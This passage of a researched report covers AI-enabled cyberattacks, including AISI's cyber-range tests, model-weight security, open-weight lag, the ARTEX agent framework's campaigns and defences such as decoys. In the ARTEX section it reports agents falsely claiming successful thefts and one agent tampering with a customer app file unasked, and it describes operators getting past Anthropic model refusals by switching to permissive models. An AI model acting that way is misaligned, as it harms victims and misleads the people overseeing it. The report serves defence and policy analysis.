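Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists other differences. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked patches from September onwards. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

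Some of these differences probably made the attack easier, and others may have made it harder. The range had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old computers, which give real attackers some of their best openings. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also cautioned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team.

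### Why the result may understate the danger

AISI concluded that the abilities of both Astra models "likely exceed" what it had demonstrated. The models approached the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

AISI also did not try to find the best set-up. A better program for directing the model, a larger budget or occasional human guidance could all improve the results. AISI had previously found that raising a model's computing limit changes which tasks it can complete. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Because GPT-6.2 Astra solved every run, the test cannot show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it.

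AISI's forecasts of AI hacking ability have also been too low. It raised them throughout 2026, but the models still progressed faster, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (in Romanian). Five months passed between the first completed run of The Last Ones and the release of a model that could solve Zero Energy.

OpenAI's restrictions matter only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In July AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one during 2027. The NCSC therefore used the Zero Energy result to urge organisations to review their defences before such a model arrives.

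## Keeping models from being stolen or copied

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra work only while the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls. Someone who copied its weights could run it elsewhere, with no monitoring and no account to ban. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave this danger as their first reason for cyberdefence. Since then, freely downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so even perfect security would keep a given ability from attackers for only a limited time.

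### What there is to steal

The weights are the most valuable target because they hold the result of all the money spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but might be able to work this out from the weights.

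Training methods are another target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of secret methods could match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power otherwise needed.

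Methods are harder to protect than weights, because weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, while an engineer can explain a method in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which means telling employees only what their work requires. Compartmentalisation also makes it harder for researchers to build on one another's ideas.

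An intruder can also take over an account, which lets them use a model but doesn't give them a copy of it. The provider can therefore end the theft by cancelling the account or key. Until then the intruder can do real damage, as attackers with stolen keys have done.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should withstand. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

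| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, limited access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, with encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
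| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. If a server can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need at least 23 days to copy out a two-terabyte file. The server could still send customers more than 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little against theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

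A single weak point can defeat all the other security measures. If a researcher keeps a spare copy of the weights on a laptop, a thief can steal it without getting past the guards at the data centre. RAND therefore warns that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others believed nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because it would require specialised hardware that nobody had developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is a first version of a standard for that level. Building what it describes may take years.

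### What developers claim to meet

Some developers have committed to securing their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to security level 3 (SL3), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic, for example, announced protections of this kind in May 2025 but did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated attackers. Other developers have made no public commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

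Outsiders can do little to check these claims. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist could offer only a personal estimate of which RAND level laboratories meet, noting that they do not state this publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of both safety and security.

In July 2025 about fifty people from government, industry and academia met in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they thought security at many AI laboratories was still closer to that of a university or start-up than an organisation guarding national secrets. They also worried that companies might learn of an intrusion late, or only when somebody else told them. These are the participants' impressions, not the results of inspections,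 and the companies may have improved since.

The participants blamed incentives more than technology. A company pays the full cost of better security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. They discussed liability rules, insurance and conditions in government contracts as ways to shift some of the cost of that harm to the company.

### Leaks, intrusions and copying through outputs

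No theft of model weights had been both confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked another model. In both cases, the people who spread the files already had access to them, so no break-in was needed.

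The absence of confirmed model thefts is weak evidence that none took place, since copying a file leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

The spring 2026 reports about Claude Mythos Preview concern unauthorised access to the model, not theft of its weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had used the restricted model without permission through one of Anthropic's outside contractors. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Even if the report was entirely correct, the group would have lost access once Anthropic closed that route. But the security of a restricted model also depends on the contractors and partners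 who can reach it.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have, so a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together.

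In July 2026 senior US officials described distillation by Chinese companies as stealing, after Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models and how much from its own engineers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits than at other work. One plausible reason is that a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier no examples to learn from. If so, refusals offer some protection against copying as well as misuse.

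### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

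The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, the lead that opened on 7 April 2026 would have closed between early August and early November. The race model from the Glasswing case, with the same invented rates, helps illustrate how much those months matter.

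| When attackers get a comparable model | Chance that attackers find a given flaw first |
|---|---|
| On the same day as defenders | 25% |
| One month later | 20% |
| Four months later | 11% |
| Seven months later | 7% |

A theft on the first day would remove the whole benefit of restricting a model's release, and a theft after a month would remove most of it. Security therefore matters most in a model's first months, even though open-weight models will eventually catch up.

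Mythos Preview lost some of its lead over other closed models almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI could still monitor and ban GPT-5.5's users, so the model helped attackers less than an equally strong open-weight model would have.

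The open-weight models took longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, also completed the network, but averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as "nearly as good" at hacking as US models.

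### The Vals test

In November 2026 Vals, which evaluates AI models, published a comparison of models attacking two simulated company networks. In one test the models had to break in through a public website, and in the other they had to take over one company's network and use it to reach another organisation's. The version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for vetted Daybreak members met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing WIRED.

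The gap was larger than average on the harder network, where GPT-6 Sol met 27 of the 31 objectives (87 per cent) and DeepSeek met 21 (68 per cent). The two models must therefore have been much closer on the easier network, and DeepSeek did slightly better on some parts. An attacker looking for a poorly defended victim may find the open-weight model almost as useful.

An attempt with DeepSeek also costs only $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make about six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, pointed out that low prices also help companies that want to test their own defences.

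Two simulated networks are a small sample, and neither result shows how the models would do against a security team that responds to the attack. GPT-6 Sol is also not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical. The test therefore measures how close open-weight models are to one restricted product, but not to the best models.

### Why the estimates differ

AISI warned in July that the four-to-seven-month lag it had measured for open-weight models did not predict when they would match the sudden advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag measured during steady progress can underestimate the delay after a jump. According to Fakti.bg, AISI has said that open-weight models with abilities comparable to those GPT-6 Astra and its successor demonstrated on the much harder Zero Energy network may appear in 2027.

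Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the US led China by six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality. Both compare countries. A defender needs to know when anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, which depends on which models developers publish and how well those models can hack.

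The choice of tests also affects how models compare. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model was roughly level with the leading US models. CAISI, using tests it had fixed in advance, found V4 behind on several of them, including one on cybersecurity. CAISI's result is the better guide because developers have a reason to publish the tests on which their models do well.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm scored models by what they did on a network, giving Mythos 80 and Kimi K3 38, but that adding a cheap piece of software erased the ranking. An open-weight model that looks months behind in a plain test may therefore be less far behind when a skilled attacker uses it. AISI likewise said it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because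 it had not tried to get the best out of them.

However, Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, warned after the Vals test that US laboratories might have stronger systems that they had not released. The lag may therefore be longer when measured against a laboratory's internal models than against the ones it sells.

The lag could also change with the supply of chips. Transformer describes leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer sees this as a reason for the United States to restrict chip exports, which might lengthen the lag. Critics reply that restrictions push China to build its own chip industry sooner.

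### Whether developers should publish weights

Open-weight models have benefits that a closed service cannot easily match. Users can run them on their own computers, so confidential data never reaches the developer. They can also adapt a model to their work, and nobody can cut off their access overnight, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Researchers can study how the model works internally, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

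Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. A company under attack can start using such a model without having to apply for trusted access and wait for approval. In the same month, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face signed an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The benefits are real even though the signatories have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Hugging Face distributes them.

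The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do none of these things, and users can usually remove trained refusals with little effort. Kimi K3 had few refusals to remove. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI found the model helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

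Lawfare has published an argument that the dispute over restricted models is already largely pointless because attackers can download extremely useful open-weight models. This is convincing for routine attacks on neglected networks but less convincing for the hardest work. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed "significantly below" the newest closed models on tasks that included developing exploits.

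How much harm comes from releasing a model's weights depends on what people can already download. Releasing a model that is weaker at hacking than existing open-weight models gives attackers almost nothing new, but releasing the strongest one yet could give thousands of people an ability that only vetted users had before. Developers can reduce that danger by letting defenders use the model before releasing the weights.

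Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, announcing that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks gives maintainers little time to repair software, as the backlog from Anthropic's open-source scan showed. A delay of several months would help defenders more, but a competitor may publish a similar model first.

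## ARTEX: attacks with a freely available AI hacking tool

A model whose weights anyone can download still needs software to run its commands, record what it finds and plan the next step. In late July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published a free program that does this, called ARTEX. By the end of October, spies and criminals had used it against hundreds of organisations.

### From testing tool to attack tool

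ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework meant for security teams checking their own systems. Autumn-27 built it as an AI-powered upgrade to ScopeSentry, a Chinese program that lists an organisation's computers and scans them for flaws, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*.

iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness, which is software wrapped around an AI model. The harness gives the model conventional tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. ARTEX does not include a model, so the user picks one, which can be a commercial model from Anthropic or OpenAI or an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

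The FBI said in its alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike linked the tool to thefts from South Korean financial firms, and the next day Autumn-27 took the code down. The developer denies responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

By then other people had copies that Autumn-27 could not withdraw. Some maintain their own versions, known as forks, and there is a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Attackers used one fork, AntiFox, to search for passwords on servers they had broken into. Publishing a hacking tool is therefore about as hard to reverse as publishing a model's weights.

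The FBI's alert mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, or control pages, exposed on the internet in early November. Some probably belong to security teams using the tool as its developer intended. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles, and only about 10 per cent also ran another tool common in attacks. Some of the others could still belong to attackers, who may keep their other tools elsewhere. Many more consoles are behind firewalls, where scans cannot count them. The 1,600 figure is better evidence of how far ARTEX has spread than of how many attackers use it.

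### What the operator does and what the agents do

The owners of ten consoles had left their entire databases open, which let the security company Check Point read the operators' instructions and the agents' records. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that operators usually set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress.

One operator wanted certificates for signing iPhone apps, which criminals can resell. Over roughly two weeks, the agents attacked ten unofficial app-signing businesses and took more than 300 certificates with their passwords. They then checked which ones still worked, and three passed every check. Check Point estimated that using the models cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

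Another operator told agents to steal cryptocurrency from hundreds of targets. Without further instructions, the agents pursued 292 objectives, exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported a successful theft because a server had returned "success", although the operator's wallet was empty. Claude made similar mistakes in the 2025 espionage campaign.

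An attack can harm its victims even if the attacker earns nothing. While looking for a way into one cryptocurrency service, an agent found exposed credentials for the storage that held the service's iPhone apps. It realised it could tamper with what customers would download and altered a file to prove it, although the operator had not told it to attack the apps. The original file was later back in place, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

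DeepSeek's small, cheap Flash models were the most common on the ten consoles, and three consoles also had American models. The researchers saw a model's safeguards interrupt an attack only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The attacker had to do little more than change settings to continue, because a weaker model was enough for these targets.

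### Three campaigns and what they took

One Chinese-speaking criminal probably carried out the South Korean thefts of late September and early October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker broke into one bank's service for brokers checking on loan applications and another bank's system for employees' mobile work. Neither was a bank's main website. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding such neglected systems, because its AI agents have time to examine all of them.

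Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group, began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days it used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person still gave instructions in Chinese at the main decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026)).

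In one of these intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rate Check Point assumed for the certificate thefts, this many tokens would cost roughly $30 to $60.

The third campaign reached its victims through a supplier. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the IT firms that small and medium-sized companies hire to run their systems. Its Cloud Backup product copies clients' emails and files, so it needs broad access to each client's Microsoft 365 account. Someone stole the product's credential, and ConnectWise has not explained how. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that the credential worked in every organisation that had approved the product.

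Microsoft said Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 "tenants", the separate Microsoft environments of individual organisations. It is unclear how much AI added. The security company Huntress saw the sign-ins move through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and thought they came from an ordinary script with a list of targets. An agent could have written and run that script, but so could any competent hacker who held the credential.

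Microsoft also gave a speed of 2,900 attempts a minute, which matches the peak of a separate password-guessing attack a few days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports just over 200 sign-ins with the stolen credentials in under four minutes, or more than 50 a minute.

### How many organisations the attackers breached

The largest numbers in the news coverage mostly count attempts. The table sets them beside the narrower counts.

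| Campaign | Widest figure | Narrower figures |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | Data on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI | 25,000 and 40,000 people at the two banks that press reports named |
| ConnectWise customers | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, according to Microsoft | Huntress saw activity at almost 1,000 and successful sign-ins at more than 300 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations targeted, according to CrowdStrike | About 140 compromised, nine with confirmed activity after the break-in |

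The South Korean figures nearly agree, and a smaller breach elsewhere could explain the difference. The ConnectWise figures measure different things. The Vanguard USA wrote that the FBI had reported "access" to more than 2,250 tenants, but the FBI wrote "attempted sign-ins". CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants, which also leaves it unclear whether the group signed in or only tried to.

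Microsoft added that most of the targeting failed but that Storm-0940 gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", without giving a number (The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026)). ConnectWise reported "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. This need not contradict Huntress, because ConnectWise cannot see into its customers' accounts.

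CrowdStrike gave CyberScoop the figure of 140, which includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The nine are the cases where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did once inside, such as installing a backdoor. The true number of serious intrusions is probably between the two.

The FBI's alert does not settle these questions because, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. For example, the alert's statement that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours comes from Microsoft's account of Storm-0940.

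### Attacks that run on stolen model accounts

ARTEX is free, but its agents use a lot of model output, and some attackers make other people pay for that output. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's network of decoy servers recorded agents searching the internet for poorly protected AI applications. The agents copied the API keys stored in these applications, tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to run the next round of searching.

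Amazon discovered the activity because the agents attacked its decoys with requests that contained their working notes. The notes listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them. It attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several China-linked groups.

Attackers can also buy stolen access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. Exposed keys are attracting more thieves. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) (in French).

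The provider can cancel a stolen key, but it first has to notice that a customer's behaviour has changed. CrowdStrike saw one intruder send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which is easy to spot. A thief who uses each of several hundred keys only lightly is much harder to notice. Key owners can help by capping their spending and keeping keys out of internet-facing applications.

### Old weaknesses found faster

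Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Some knocked services offline and others breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) (in Portuguese). Attackers got in through default or leaked passwords, badly protected interfaces between programs and set-up mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They did not need newly discovered software flaws, or even known ones left unpatched.

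The NCSC considered the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost new. It warned that attackers can now take minutes to find a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years (UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*). This fits its May 2025 forecast that, until 2027, AI would mostly improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. The finding is based on attacks with cheap models on exposed systems, so it is limited evidence about the strongest models, which found unknown flaws in AISI's hardened network.

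Low costs make more targets worth attacking. A criminal who wants money will attack when the chance of success multiplied by what a success would earn is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose a small accountancy firm's files are worth £2,000 to a thief and an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, so an attempt earns £40 on average. If the attempt takes a day of a hacker's time worth £200, it isn't worthwhile. If an agent can make the attempt for £10, the firm becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed.

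The same invented figures show why basic security still helps. If the firm cuts the chance of success to 0.2 per cent by replacing its default passwords and taking an old server offline, an attempt earns £4 on average and is again not worth £10. The calculation does not apply to state spies, who may want one particular ministry's files at almost any price.

### Defenders without AI of their own

In October 2025 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a divide between "haves" who could use AI to defend themselves and a "whole swathe" of the economy that could not (The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*). The NCSC expects AI defences to become the best protection against tools like ARTEX, but says they will take time to mature and that organisations should get the basics right first.

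Even well-funded defenders cannot simply copy the attackers, because an AI agent that crashes a server may stop the defender's business but does the attacker no harm. Dave Chismon, who is responsible for security architecture at the NCSC, called this an "inconvenient truth", according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He recommends automating the least risky actions first, which often means letting the AI advise a person but not make changes itself. The British government plans a national system of AI defences called Cyber Shield, but small firms cannot rely on it yet.

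Replacing a default password costs almost nothing, but finding every forgotten system that has one takes staff time that a small council or clinic lacks. Some help is available in Britain, where organisations with a turnover under £20 million receive free cyber liability insurance if they certify their whole operation under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme (HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025)).

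Organisations can also hire outside specialists, as The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) suggests for those without the resources to watch their own networks. This is sensible for most small firms, but it concentrates risk. In the ConnectWise case, intruders got in through a backup tool used by the professionals the companies had hired. Specialists can also be in short supply during a surge of attacks, so a firm that waits until it is under attack may not find one.

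### Defences that work whatever model the attacker uses

Once attackers run their own models or switch between providers, defenders have to rely on measures in their own networks. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from observed attacks and is stronger for some measures than for others.

The NCSC's first advice is to find out which systems can be reached from the internet and to close off those that only staff or partners need. This prevents an AI agent on the internet from testing their login pages. The South Korean breaches support this advice because both systems served a limited group of users, and the banks could perhaps have connected those users through a private network.

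Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts, and none succeeded. Account lockouts, which limit the number of guesses, blocked almost 98 per cent of the attempts. That left only about nine real guesses per account, so the speed of the attack was nearly useless.

The same group then got into customers' systems with stolen ConnectWise credentials. These belong to software and involve no user sign-in, so passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on the user's device, would not have stopped the attack. Defenders also have to limit what each piece of software can reach and replace its keys regularly. Vapor Panda used keys from a 2022 file to read the mail of a Greek government body, which had probably never changed them.

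The NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026), 88 per cent of the intrusions through published flaws that CrowdStrike recorded in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. Patching would have done little in the British incidents, however, because the weaknesses were in passwords and settings. Many organisations also cannot patch that fast, and the NCSC tells them to take systems offline if they cannot maintain them properly.

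A defender who cannot keep an intruder out can still isolate the affected machine or account, but must do so quickly. In an attack on educational institutions described by the security company Kaspersky, an AI agent moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The attackers had broken in by hand more than two weeks earlier, however, so there had been plenty of time to notice them. The FBI observes that ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network and may set off alarms. These help only if a person or program has permission to act on them.

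The ConnectWise case shows how long the ordinary process takes. According to Huntress, the main sweep through customers' accounts lasted two hours and 21 minutes on the morning of 15 October. ConnectWise shut off access to the backup service on 17 October, nearly two days after the sweep ended.

Backups help only if an organisation can reach them. ConnectWise found no sign that the intruders had touched its customers' stored backups, but customers could not restore anything while the service was off (iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026)). Recovery also means removing what the intruder left behind. In one customer's account, somebody had added credentials that were valid until 2028 to two other trusted programs. Restoring files would not have removed these credentials, and they would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled its own.

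### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that no legitimate user has reason to use, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. Decoys long predate AI agents, but agents seem unusually likely to fall for them. Horizon3, a security company, tested 21 AI models and found that they fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

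Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes the difference to the models' training on public security data, which teaches them to open anything that looks like login details. If decoys worked independently at those rates, a model would get past three about 1 per cent of the time and a person about 25 per cent. In practice, a model that recognises one fake is more likely to recognise the next.

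Horizon3, which sells automated security tests, published the research in June, before the current models came out. Antani himself expects that capable attackers may see through the deception. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, so models may be improving more slowly at this than at attacking.

Amazon has evidence from real attackers. One of its decoys posed as a connector that lets AI models use tools. An intruder took about a third of a second to pick out the tool that handed over fake cloud credentials, and tried the credentials within ten seconds. It carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes and tried five ways of copying out the worthless data. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It also sees only the intruders who touch its decoys, so it cannot tell how many others there were.

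Decoys suit defenders with few resources because planting a fake password costs almost nothing. A small organisation with nobody on duty at night could set its systems to automatically lock any account or machine that uses the fake password. Few legitimate users would trigger the lock, so it is close to the low-risk automation that Chismon recommends.

Results that Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singaporean company, published in August also support investing in defences inside the network. All ten models it tested broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between machines. GPT-6 Astra and its successor have since done both on AISI's hardened range, so defenders may keep this advantage only until cheap models catch up.

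### The FBI's Countershift campaign

On 30 November the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations cope with faster attacks. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and companies, utilities, police departments and county governments of any size can join. *FBI launches Countershift to help firms fight faster AI cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau describes six changes in how attackers work and recommends one action in response to each.

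Two of these actions are closely relevant to the ConnectWise case. The FBI tells organisations to decide in advance who may cut off an account or interrupt a service in an emergency, and which protections can act without approval. It also tells them to know what each software key can access and how to disable it. Another action, checking software updates before installing them, can conflict with patching within hours, so organisations need a check that takes minutes.

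The campaign runs until 1 March 2027, and it is too early to know whether it will change what organisations do. Similar advice has a long record of being ignored. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) traces recent guidance from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) back to matters discussed at a US congressional hearing in 1998. An organisation that left a default password in place for years probably did not lack advice. A field office that helps a county find its exposed systems would probably do more good than another list of advice.

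The FBI also asks victims to report attacks early so that it can warn others, which might have helped in the ConnectWise case. Huntress found that the address behind the sweep of 15 October had been used to guess passwords at four law firms on the two days before. The guesses failed, and an organisation that sees failed guesses every day would rarely think to report them.

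## Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe

The intruders who used ARTEX stole passwords, certificates and personal data, but nobody is known to have died as a result. People who call AI-enabled cyberattacks a catastrophic risk expect something much worse. The damage from past cyberattacks, mostly carried out without AI, gives some idea of how much worse AI-enabled attacks would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

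### What cyberattacks have cost so far

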